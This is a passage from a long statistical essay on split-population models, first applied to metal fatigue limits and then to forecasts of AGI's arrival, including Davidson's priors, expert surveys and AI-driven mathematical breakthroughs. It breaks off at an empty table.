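Parts in service go through far fewer cycles per second than specimens in an ultrasonic machine, so the late fractures could in principle be caused by the speed. Fitzka and colleagues compared slower and ultrasonic tests for each type of metal. For high-strength steel, the best check is a Japanese test at 100 cycles a second, which ran for more than three years to reach ten billion cycles. Its results agreed with those at 20,000 cycles a second. For Ti-6Al-4V, Fitzka and colleagues ran nine specimens at 55 cycles a second and eight at about 20,000, and the average lives differed by a factor of 1.1.

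Some other metals do last longer in fast tests. Specimens of one cast aluminium alloy lasted five to ten times as long, because moisture from the air, which makes the metal brittle, had too little time to reach the crack tip. Testing in water removed most of the difference. Mild steels also last longer at high speed, because their softer grains resist rapid deformation. A fast test can overheat a specimen, but pauses and air cooling can keep the temperature rise to 5–10°C.

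Apart from overheating, the known distortions make metal look more durable than it is, so they cannot explain the late fractures in high-strength steel. But they weaken the evidence for a permanent limit in mild steel, since a specimen that survives a billion fast cycles might not have survived a billion slow ones.

### A separate limit for each specimen

The simplest model with a fatigue limit dates from 1914. Stromeyer gave every specimen the same limit, γ, and related its life N to the stress S by

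log N = β₀ + β₁ · log(S − γ) + random error,

for any S above γ. Because β₁ is negative, life grows without bound as the stress comes down towards γ. At or below γ, nothing breaks.

In *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* (2022), Meeker, Escobar and colleagues consider a single fatigue limit for all specimens unreasonable, because specimens differ in surface finish, in stresses left over from manufacture and in many other ways. In *Estimating Fatigue Curves With the Random Fatigue-Limit Model* (1997), Francis Pascual and William Meeker, the statistician who developed the chip model, had already kept Stromeyer's formula but given each specimen its own limit, γ, drawn from a lognormal or Weibull distribution.

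The result is a split-population model in which p depends on the stress:

p(S) = the share of specimens whose limit γ is below S.

For example, suppose the limits are lognormal with a median of 400 MPa and a spread of about 5%. Then 2% of specimens would eventually break at 360 MPa, 15% at 380, 50% at 400 and 84% at 420. The model also explains why lives vary more at low stress. If β₁ is −2, a specimen tested 10 MPa above its own limit lasts 16 times as long as one tested 40 MPa above.

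Meeker and colleagues fitted a related model, also with a flat limit, to 72 specimens of Ti-6Al-4V. At the lowest stress, 414 MPa, 28 of the 37 specimens were still whole when their tests ended, after 30 to 47 million cycles. The model estimates that 97.5% would eventually break at this stress, whereas a simple count of the broken specimens would give 24%. The 95% interval for the model's estimate is wide, from 71% to 99.97%, even though it leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

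The random fatigue-limit model assumes that, beyond the longest test, Stromeyer's formula still holds and a specimen stressed below its own limit never breaks. The data cannot confirm either assumption, and the model's curves level off whether or not the metal has a limit. *Bayesian inference and model comparison for metallic fatigue data* (2015) fitted the model to tests of 75S-T6, an aluminium alloy now called 7075, and each percentile of the fitted lives quickly levelled off at its own stress. Yet in Sonsino's study, 7075 was one of the two aircraft alloys that lost 15% of their strength with each tenfold increase in cycles. Meeker and colleagues accept that such a model can be useful for a metal with no limit, if it fits well and nobody extrapolates to stresses outside the tests.

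### A second cause behind the plateau

The model also allows for only one cause of failure. Suppose engineers test 100 specimens at one stress for ten million cycles. Surface cracks break 30 of them within the first million, and no more break in the remaining nine million. A split-population model estimates p at 30%, with an interval of roughly 21% to 39%. By Maller and Zhou's test, the follow-up would be sufficient, because the period without failures was nine times as long as the period in which the 30 failures occurred. If the engineers kept testing, cracks from inclusions would break another 40 specimens between 100 million and a billion cycles.

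The 30% estimate was correct for surface cracks, where the plateau was real, but wrong as a forecast of how many specimens would ever break. A larger sample would only have narrowed the interval around 30%. Hard drives also fail first from early defects and later from wear, but engineers expect moving parts to wear out, whereas they did not expect steel to break from inside.

A test on nitinol, a nickel–titanium alloy used in medical implants, shows such a gap in real data. Meeker and colleagues report that, at one level of strain, five specimens broke early and five more broke after a long gap. The early fractures in this alloy mostly started at inclusions, so the inclusions were the fast cause. An engineer who stopped the test during the gap would have seen a plateau.

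The hidden cause can also appear when conditions change. Fitzka and colleagues describe tests of Ti-6Al-4V from three manufacturers. Under equal push and pull, one manufacturer's metal broke only from the surface, and none of its specimens failed after more than five million cycles. With a steady pull added, metal from all three broke from the inside after more than five million cycles. Hydrogen has a similar effect on steel. Furuya and colleagues report that it greatly lowers the strength of specimens that break from the inside but hardly affects those that break from the surface. In one softer steel that had never broken from the inside, a specimen did so after absorbing hydrogen.

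Removing the fast cause of failure does not make a part last for ever either. *Mechanical and Fatigue Properties of a Laser Powder Bed Fusion Ti6Al4V Alloy*, a 2026 review of 3D-printed titanium, finds no support for the idea that fatigue strength always levels off. Manufacturers can polish such parts and press them at high temperature to close pores, which suppresses surface cracks. In one study of specimens treated this way, fractures started at internal defects instead, and fatigue strength was still falling at a billion load cycles.

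## How forecasts of AGI's arrival treat "never"

Engineers who doubt that steel has a fatigue limit can test more specimens for longer, but forecasters of AGI have a single case and cannot get another. In a split-population model of AGI's arrival, p is the probability that AGI ever arrives, and G(t) is the probability that it has arrived by time t if it is ever going to. The T years of AI research so far are one censored observation with likelihood 1 − p · G(T), which is largest when p is zero. Taken alone, a record with no AGI in it therefore always favours "never", however short it is. To get another answer, a forecaster has to take p from outside the record or use a curve that assumes p is 1.

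### Davidson's model of repeated failure

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases its forecast almost entirely on the fact that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can match any human at virtually every cognitive task without costing more than the human would. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at Dartmouth. Once a year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not exist. Davidson asks what, at the start of 2021, this person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

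In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and a beta distribution describes the uncertainty about that chance. The resulting waiting time follows a beta-geometric distribution, a discrete relative of the exponential-gamma model. Two numbers fix it. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of AGI in the first year of trying. The number of "virtual successes", v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

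1 / (1/f + n/v).

With f = 1/300 and v = 1, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen 300 years with one success. By the end of 2020, 64 real years have passed without success, so the chance for 2021 is 1/364.

Davidson took f = 1/300 as his central value and thought anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he based this range on comparisons with ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, inventions that transformed work, other current research goals, and famous mathematical conjectures. He called all the arguments fairly weak. But he had a good reason not to use the simplest rule, Laplace's rule of succession, which sets f at 1/2 and implies a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of the Dartmouth meeting.

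With one virtual success, the chance that n years pass without AGI is

β / (β + n), where β = 1/f − 1.

This is the exponential-gamma curve with r = 1 and α = 299 years. The probability that AGI has not arrived falls towards zero, so under this model AGI always arrives eventually. The chance that it has arrived reaches 50% after 299 years of effort and 97% after 10,000.

### The weight on "AGI is impossible"

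Davidson added "never" as a separate model in which the chance of success is zero every year. He gave it a starting weight of 10% in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one. He kept these weights small because most experts think AGI is feasible in principle and because humans show that general intelligence can exist. In the central estimate, he split the other 90% equally between models that count trials in calendar years, in researcher-years and in computing power.

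Each year without AGI shifts weight towards "impossible", because that model predicted the failure with certainty and the others did not. One of Davidson's calculations starts with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on the calendar-year model with f = 1/300:

- If AGI is impossible, the chance of 64 failures by 2020 is 1. Multiplying by the starting weight gives 0.200.
- If the calendar-year model is right, the chance is 299/363, or 0.824. Multiplying by 0.80 gives 0.659.
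- The new weight on "impossible" is 0.200 / (0.200 + 0.659), or 23%.

The calendar-year model alone gives a 4.2% (16/379) chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Since it now has only 77% of the weight, the combined chance is 3.2%.

The size of the shift depends on how soon the other model expected success. Davidson repeated the calculation for several values of f.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% starting weight | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 |
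|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

In the last two rows, greater initial optimism lowers the forecast, because 64 years without AGI give an optimist more reason to conclude that it is impossible. With Laplace's rule, the weight on "impossible" would have reached 94%.

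The arithmetic is the same as for the invented prison cohort, where someone still out at month 24 had a 92% chance of never going back. Hundreds of returns to prison fixed the timing distribution in that example, but nothing fixes it for AGI. Davidson found the large shifts towards "impossible" implausible and treated them as a strong reason to prefer values of f below 1/20. That is a fair use of judgment, but it means he chose the timing distribution partly on the basis of a prior opinion about "never".

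With f = 1/300, each year without AGI is only weak evidence that AGI is impossible. Six more such years raise the weight on "impossible" from 23.3% in 2020 to 23.6% at the end of 2026, and it would not reach 50% until about 2853. The weight cannot fall, because the model takes in only the inputs to research and the absence of AGI. Over the last 18 months of that period, AI improved faster than almost everyone had forecast, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A forecaster who watched those systems improve would probably lower the weight on "impossible". Davidson intended the result as a starting point for such corrections.

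He also showed why the weights have to change, a step he had at first thought optional. Suppose a button either has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one, and Alex gives each possibility 50%. If Alex never updates these weights, each press has a 25% chance of a sound, and the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 58%. This contradicts Alex's belief that there is a 50% chance the button will never sound. With updating, three silent presses raise the weight on "never" to 89%, and the chance of a sound in the first three presses is 44%, which is consistent with that belief.

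### How much difference the "impossible" model makes

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, explains the report in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) and concludes that this and Davidson's other extensions mostly have no particularly large effect. That is true of forecasts for 2036, but the effect is large at longer range. In the calendar-year model with f = 1/300, seen from 2020, the median date of arrival is 2383, and AGI is 90% likely by 5287. A 20% starting weight on "impossible" moves the median to 2699, and the probability of AGI never reaches 90%.

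Even the small effect on 2036 mostly disappears if the forecaster adjusts f to compensate. Davidson thought some adjustment reasonable, since he chose f partly by considering the chance of success in the first century of effort. The calendar-year model puts that chance at 25%. To keep it there with 20% on "impossible", f has to rise to about 1/221. The forecast for 2036 is then 4.0%, close to the original 4.2%. By the year 3000, the forecast is 59% with the 20% on "impossible" and 73% without it. As with product A in the grocery tests, a different share of "never" hardly changes the near forecast once the timing is adjusted.

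Davidson's researcher-year model implies something close to "never", though not explicitly. A trial in this model is a 1% increase in total research to date. Trials come at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows exponentially, but once that number levels off, each further 1% takes longer than the last. Davidson assumed that growth stops in 2100. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until then, the chance of still having no AGI is 60% after 300 years of effort, 51% after 10,000 and 41% after 1.2 million. With growth of 12.9%, the figures are 35%, 32% and 28%. The chance does eventually approach zero, but so slowly that for practical purposes it has a plateau, well above the 10% Davidson gave to "impossible".

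Davidson's central forecast across all the models was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His figures for the separate models imply that the weight on "impossible" had grown from 10% to about 13% by 2020. That leaves about 67% for arrival after 2100, much of it in the very long tails. Most of the probability is therefore on a long wait, and the explicit "never" accounts for less than a fifth of the chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

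### Survey curves that have to reach 100%

In a survey, each expert usually gives a few pairs of numbers, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another, and analysts then draw a curve through the pairs. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from two leading AI conferences and received answers from 738 of the 4,271 it contacted. According to Epoch AI's review of AGI forecasts, AI Impacts extended each person's answers by fitting a gamma distribution, and Epoch's analysts did the same.

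The cumulative curve of a gamma distribution always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will ever build AGI. The fit treats that doubt as a belief that AGI will take a long time. In the 2022 survey, the combined curve reached 74% by 2100 and 90% by 2148, and the 2148 date depends heavily on the assumption that the curve eventually approaches 100%.

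The effect is easiest to see in a forecast with only two points. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave AGI-like "transformative" AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He also put the chance by 2036 at more than 10%, but Epoch AI left that out of the fit. A gamma curve starting in 2022, with a shape of about 0.5, passes through the two points and reproduces Epoch AI's other figures. A split-population curve with p = 0.74 and a constant hazard of 3% a year also passes through both points.

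| Year | Gamma curve | Split-population curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 24% | 16% |
| 2036 | 32% | 25% |
| 2050 | 44% | 42% |
| 2060 | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 67% | 67% |
| 2200 | 86% | 74% |
| Never | 0% | 26% |

Karnofsky's statements are consistent with both columns. Epoch AI reported a 90% date of 2241 for him, but only the first column has a 90% date. According to the review, however, the extrapolation has "an important subjective component" and will miss some of what forecasters believe.

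Epoch AI also fitted a gamma curve to every published model before averaging them, which removed Davidson's "impossible" share. His model had 28% of the weight, so the lost share was only about 4% of the combined forecast. But the combined forecast didn't reach 90% until 3022, and a date that far into the tail is sensitive to even a few percentage points of "never". A survey could avoid the problem by asking each respondent for the probability that AGI never arrives.

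### Forecasts that stop at a date

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave a 1.0% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median among all the experts was 85% by 2100.

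These forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Todd found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress.

The remaining 25.2% combines "after 2100" with "never", so the published medians are compatible with any value of p, the probability that AGI ever arrives, from 0.748 to 1. Between 2050 and 2100, the probability that AGI has not yet arrived falls from 79.5% to 25.2%, a hazard of about 2.3% a year. If that rate continued, only 8% would be left by 2150, and nearly all of the 25.2% would mean "later". But a group whose doubts were entirely about "never" could have given the same three numbers. The medians also come from different people at different dates, so together they may not match any one person's forecast.

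The tournament teams' written arguments suggest that some of the remainder was "never". Their reasons for longer timelines included deliberate slowdowns, a catastrophe from another cause that interrupts AI development, and the possibility that we live in a simulation where AGI cannot be built. Only the simulation argument resembles Davidson's "impossible" model. A permanent ban or a catastrophe would cut the hazard to zero partway through, as a turning point does in Maltz's "critical time" model for parolees, so AGI could be possible and still never arrive.

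Another tournament question asked for dates instead of a probability. Forecasters gave the years by which they were 5%, 50% and 95% sure that a single AI system would pass a set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median answers were 2035, 2060 and 2120. Someone who sees a 10% chance of "never" can be at most 90% sure that this will happen by any given year, so they cannot consistently give a 95% year.

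Answers also shifted with the definition and the wording. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply and fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world as much. That is lower than the 20.5% by 2050 for Bostrom's affirmation, despite the later date. For a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, the median superforecaster gave 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the median expert gave 16% and 10%. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070, so a remainder calculated from such answers is rough.

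### A mean date that does not exist

People often state their AGI forecast as one number, such as "my timeline is two years". In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Koby Lewis asked what that number means. According to PulseAugur's summary of the post, *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean*, the speaker may mean the expected value, the median or some other percentile. Lewis favours the median or another percentile, partly because any chance that AGI never arrives leaves the expected value undefined.

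A mean date is the sum of each possible date multiplied by its probability, but "never" has a probability and no date. Treating it as an infinitely long wait makes the mean infinite, whether the probability of "never" is 40% or 0.1%. There is a mean date given that AGI arrives, but it leaves out p.

The mean wait can be infinite even when a model rules out "never". Under Davidson's calendar-year model with one virtual success, AGI is certain to come eventually and the median wait from 1956 is 299 years, but the mean is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly. If every wait longer than 1,000 years counts as 1,000, the mean is about 440 years, and with a limit of a million years it is about 2,400. The mean is finite only when the number of virtual successes is above 1, and Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

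A median exists whenever p is above 0.5, but it can get much later as p falls. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it comes at all, has a constant hazard of 20% a year.

| Chance of "never" | Date with 10% probability | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 10% | 7 months | 4.1 years |
| 30% | 9 months | 6.3 years |
| 45% | 12 months | 12 years |
| 50% or more | 13 months or more | none |

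*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argues for quoting the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median, because a government trying to prevent a catastrophe should plan for an early arrival. The table shows a statistical advantage too, since the 10% date hardly moves when the probability of "never" changes, and two people who disagree about "never" can still nearly agree on that date.

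A forecast can also appear to change when people compare different summary statistics. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a correction after newspapers compared its earlier most likely dates with its newer medians, according to a page on Longterm Wiki. The most likely date usually comes before the median when a distribution has a long right tail, so the comparison exaggerated how much later the forecast had become.

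### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts give much earlier dates than Davidson's model or the 2022 tournament, and they define AGI in several ways. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He uses the term for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

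Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. An estimate on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027.

| Forecaster | What counts as AGI | Forecast | Left for "later" or "never" |
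|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 | 50% |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years | No figure |
| Astral Codex Ten, mid-2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 75% |
| Colbourn, January 2026 | AI able to automate further AI development | 10% in 2026 | 90% |

None of these figures separates "later" from "never". Legg's leaves at most 50% for "never", and Hassabis's leaves nothing for it unless the listener supplies a probability. One reader of Astral Codex Ten offered to bet against the 25% at odds of 3 to 1. That bet would test the date, but it would pay the same whether AGI came in 2028 or never.

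In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. If Huang and Brockman are right under some reasonable definition, p is 1 for that definition, and "never" remains possible only for stricter ones.

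If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's calendar-year model with f = 1/300 gives a 1/370 chance, or about 0.3%, that it arrives in 2027. Legg's 50% by 2028 is about 185 times as high. The chance that AGI is impossible explains almost none of this gap, since giving impossibility a starting weight of 20% only lowers the 2027 figure from 0.27% to 0.21%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Davidson's AGI has to match any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost. Most of it probably comes from evidence about the abilities of current systems, which Davidson deliberately excluded and Legg and Hassabis can use.

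Todd reviewed company leaders' forecasts and found them mostly a little too optimistic, with developments they predicted within six months taking six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years were off by the same factor, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. Todd compared the forecasts with only 18 months of progress, which is enough to check the leaders' short-term timing but not whether any of them has underestimated the chance that AGI never arrives.

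## Which lessons hold for a one-time event

For a prison cohort, 1 − p is the share who never return, and if the records run long enough, an analyst can see the cumulative share who have returned level off near p. For AGI, 1 − p is only a forecaster's probability that it will never arrive, and there is no plateau to observe. Until AGI arrives, the record stays at zero, as it would if AGI were impossible.

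### How waiting changes the chance of "never"

Davidson's calculation of the weight on "impossible" in 2020 is one case of Bayes' rule, which shows how the belief should change as years pass. Let q be the probability a forecaster gives to "never" at the start (not the monthly probability in the parole model). Let S(t) be the chance that AGI has still not arrived by time t if it is ever going to, which is 1 − G(t). After a wait of length t, the chance of "never" is

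q / (q + (1 − q) · S(t)).

Suppose two forecasters each start with a 10% probability that AGI will never arrive (q = 0.1). The first thought that AGI, if it was coming at all, had an even chance of arriving by now, so S = 0.5. The second put that chance at 90%, so S = 0.1. Since AGI has not arrived, the first should raise the probability of "never" to 18% and the second should raise it to 53%.

The forecaster has to supply both q and the timing curve. The table always starts from q = 0.1 and assumes that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, 70 years after the Dartmouth meeting.

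| Assumed chance of success, if AGI is coming | S at the end of 2026 | Chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 in the first year, then falling, from 1956 | 0.81 | 12% |
| 1/50 in the first year, then falling, from 2000 | 0.65 | 15% |
| 1/50 in the first year, then falling, from 1956 | 0.41 | 21% |
| 2% every year from 1956 | 0.24 | 31% |
| 5% every year from 1956 | 0.03 | 80% |

The top row is Davidson's calendar-year model. The second row starts in 2000 because, as Davidson notes, computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. On that view, the failures of the 1960s are weak evidence about AGI, since nobody then had the machines for it.

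The flat record contains some information about timing. It is about 29 times as probable under the slow curve in the top row as under the fast curve in the bottom row. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave 45% to each of those two curves and 10% to "never". By the end of 2026, the fast curve has fallen to 3%, while the slow one has risen to 76% and "never" to 21%. The record provides the least evidence on the distinction a forecaster most wants to make, between "slow" and "never", where the odds have moved only from 4.5 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1.

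An estimate of the chance that a one-time event never happens therefore depends just as much on the assumed timing distribution, and longer follow-up does not reduce that dependence as it can for a cohort. A third year of prison data can show whether former prisoners are still returning, whereas a seventy-first year without AGI only adds one more year in which it has not happened.

The test for sufficient follow-up can't be applied to AGI, because it measures the gap after the last event and AGI has no earlier events. The nearest substitute is to calculate how long we would have to wait without AGI for "never" to become 90% likely. If the initial probability of "never" is q = 0.1, then S, the probability of waiting that long for an AGI that will eventually arrive, has to fall to about 0.012. With a 5% chance every year, that takes 86 years, from 1956 to 2042. With Davidson's curve, it takes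 about 24,000 years.

If a forecaster applies the formula consistently, their probability that AGI will never arrive rises every year until AGI arrives, then drops to zero. This can mislead anyone who follows the forecasts over time. If q is 0.1 and S after ten years is 0.5, there is a 45% chance that AGI will have arrived by then and the figure will be zero, and a 55% chance that it will not have arrived and the figure will be about 18%. The expected figure is therefore still the original 10%.

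### Choosing comparison technologies

Forecasters take the timing curve from other cases because a single event's record cannot supply it. A list of past technologies overrepresents those that worked, just as a release cohort overrepresents people who keep returning to prison. The table shows the first-year chance of success that Davidson derived from each of his four comparison classes.

| Comparison class | First-year chance | Davidson's rating |
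|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

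Epoch AI points out that these choices greatly affect the result. The top row includes only "feasible" technologies, all of which can be built by definition, so it can be used to estimate how long success takes but not how often it never comes. Davidson acknowledges a selection bias in the list of successful fields and tried to allow for it in the cautious figure, but that adjustment slows the timing without adding failures. Of the three technology classes, only the 2020 list was drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and Davidson had very little confidence in the numbers from it.

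The conjectures have the best data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia and drew a Kaplan–Meier curve for them, counting the unsolved ones as censored. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits closely, which gives the 1/170. Bergal warns that people may better remember old conjectures that were solved, and that unusually hard ones may be more famous.

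Leaving out the unsolved cases does far more damage. In 2010 *New Scientist* published an estimate, based on 18 solved problems, that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling P versus NP by 2024. (The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) A reader objected that the method used only solved problems. For example, suppose mathematicians pose conjectures at a steady pace for a century and have a 1% chance a year of solving each, so that the true average wait is 100 years. By the end of the century they have solved 37% of the conjectures, after an average wait of 28 years. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) analyzes 61 proofs since 1960 but still leaves out open conjectures, and refuted ones too, because they have no completed waiting time.

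Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, 84 of them still open. An exponential curve with a rate of 1% a year fitted adequately, as did three others. The exponential and their lognormal both leave 37% of conjectures open after 100 years, but after 500 years the exponential leaves 0.7% open and the lognormal about 5%. None of the four curves allows for a share of conjectures that are never solved, so the study could not detect one. The exponential's half-life is 69 years, against 117 in Bergal's data, although both lists of conjectures came from Wikipedia.

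### When the hazard jumps

Those figures looked like a reasonable guide to the next decade of mathematics until 2026, when AI systems began solving open problems in large numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer than 32.

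This rough reconstruction shows what a split-population model would have implied at the end of 2025 for 100 open problems, each posed 70 years earlier. Hisano and Sornette's rate implies that mathematicians solve about half of all problems within 70 years. In one model that matches this, every problem can be solved and the hazard is 1% a year. In another, only 60% of problems can be solved (p = 0.6), and the hazard for those is 2.6% a year.

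| Forecast for the 100 open problems | No never-solved share | Split-population model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the next six months | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved eventually | 100 | 19 |
| Time until 32 are solved | 39 years | Never |

The split model would have predicted that 81 of the 100 problems would never be solved, but the number solved passed its ceiling of 19 within months. Other values of p would have fit equally well at 70 years, with ceilings anywhere from almost none to all 100. The model without a never-solved share did better on the ceiling but was about as wrong on the timing. Both models assume that a problem's chance of being solved next year follows from its chances so far. In 2026 the chances changed for many problems at once, much as they seem to have done for product A's reluctant households in week 47.

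Hisano and Sornette themselves concluded that the data could not support a firm answer because mathematics was changing too much, mainly through growth in the number of mathematicians. Their best guess was a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. It was not, but this is weak evidence against their estimate, which gave that outcome a 59% chance.

The quiet stretches before the jump are also a reason for caution about trends in AI progress, which forecasters watch because AGI itself has no trend to follow. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out, is a more dramatic case. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that mathematicians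 had ruled out zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie, never from a strip of constant width. In June 2026 the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) listed the hypothesis as unresolved. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that ruled out zeros from a strip on each side, a quarter of the region in all. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

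Expectations of AI had been lower not long before. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt was asked for the hardest problem AI could solve. He took a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, as a good baseline. AI exceeded that level within the year.

However, these examples are all plateaus that ended, so they are a selected sample. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372, which leaves more than 90% with no reported progress. A long stretch without progress is therefore weak evidence of a barrier, but a sudden breakthrough on one problem is also weak evidence about whether the next will be solved.

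Forecasts of AGI depend on how the forecaster counts time. Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year counts as an attempt, 8% if each 1% increase in total research does, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system does. The last figure is higher partly because he starts that clock later. Counting inputs lets the estimated chance per year rise when research speeds up, which counting calendar years does not.

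A forecaster should not just update the conjecture class with the new figures. Solving 32 problems out of 100 in six months implies a hazard of about 0.77 a year, some 130 times Davidson's 1/170. That is too high for the first-year chance of AGI, and part of the rise came from progress in AI, which the class was meant to help predict. The rate may also fall again, since the problems solved first were probably the easier ones for AI. If the count then levels off at, say, 45, the remaining 55 will again look like problems that will never be solved.

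### What counts as arrival

Maltz's estimate of p for one cohort changed with the definition of failure. For a one-time event, changing the definition can change the answer from "not yet" to "already here", as in the disagreement over GPT-6 Astra.

Even in mathematics, where proofs are unusually clear events, it can be hard to decide what counts as an event and when it happened. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI describes 63% of its 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Its success rate on the 4,000 problems is therefore about 6% counting only full solutions and about 8% including special cases. Quanta Magazine reports that a website tracking problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A hazard rate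 calculated from the website would therefore be too high for that period and too low for the years before.

Something similar could happen with AGI if people agree only in hindsight that a system had qualified. Suppose that, if AGI has arrived, there is a chance m that the forecaster's chosen judge has not recognised it. Then, if AGI was coming, the chance that none has been recorded yet is S + m · (1 − S) instead of S. With q = 0.1, S = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the chance of "never" is 28% instead of 53%. The wait is therefore weaker evidence for "never" when the definition of AGI is vague or the forecaster has less trust in the judge.

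### A separate "never" or a slow tail

A forecaster can allow for a long delay before AGI by setting aside an explicit probability for "never", as Davidson did, or by using an arrival-time distribution with a slowly declining tail, like that of the exponential-gamma model.

The best argument for an explicit "never" is that some barriers are permanent. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. By 1970 mathematicians had proved that no such procedure can exist, and one of the October 2026 proofs extends this to solutions in fractions. Someone who waited those 70 years for the procedure would have seen only years without success, as has someone waiting for AGI since 1956, and for the procedure the right answer was "never". A slow tail would have given it a small chance every year forever.

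The Riemann hypothesis, also on Hilbert's list, went 126 years without a proof before one was found. It took less time to settle Hilbert's question about equations, where the answer was that no such procedure exists, so the length of the wait did not indicate whether success was possible. That question was settled by an argument showing why the procedure could not exist. Nobody has such an argument for AGI, and human brains are evidence against a barrier in principle. They are weaker evidence against a barrier of cost, which also matters under Davidson's definition.

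The case for the slow tail rests partly on forecasting records and partly on how each model responds when conditions change. In the grocery tests, most of the improvement in forecasts came from letting buying rates vary, and adding a never-buying share helped little. The table below compares two forecasters at the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived by then. One uses Davidson's calendar-year curve with no "never". The other puts 30% on "never" and uses a somewhat faster curve for the rest, chosen so that both give the same chance of AGI by 2100. Each row shows how that chance changes if research speeds up from 2027, so that each calendar year counts as 10 or 100 years at the old pace.

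| Pace of research | Slow tail, no "never" | 30% on "never" |
|---|---|---|
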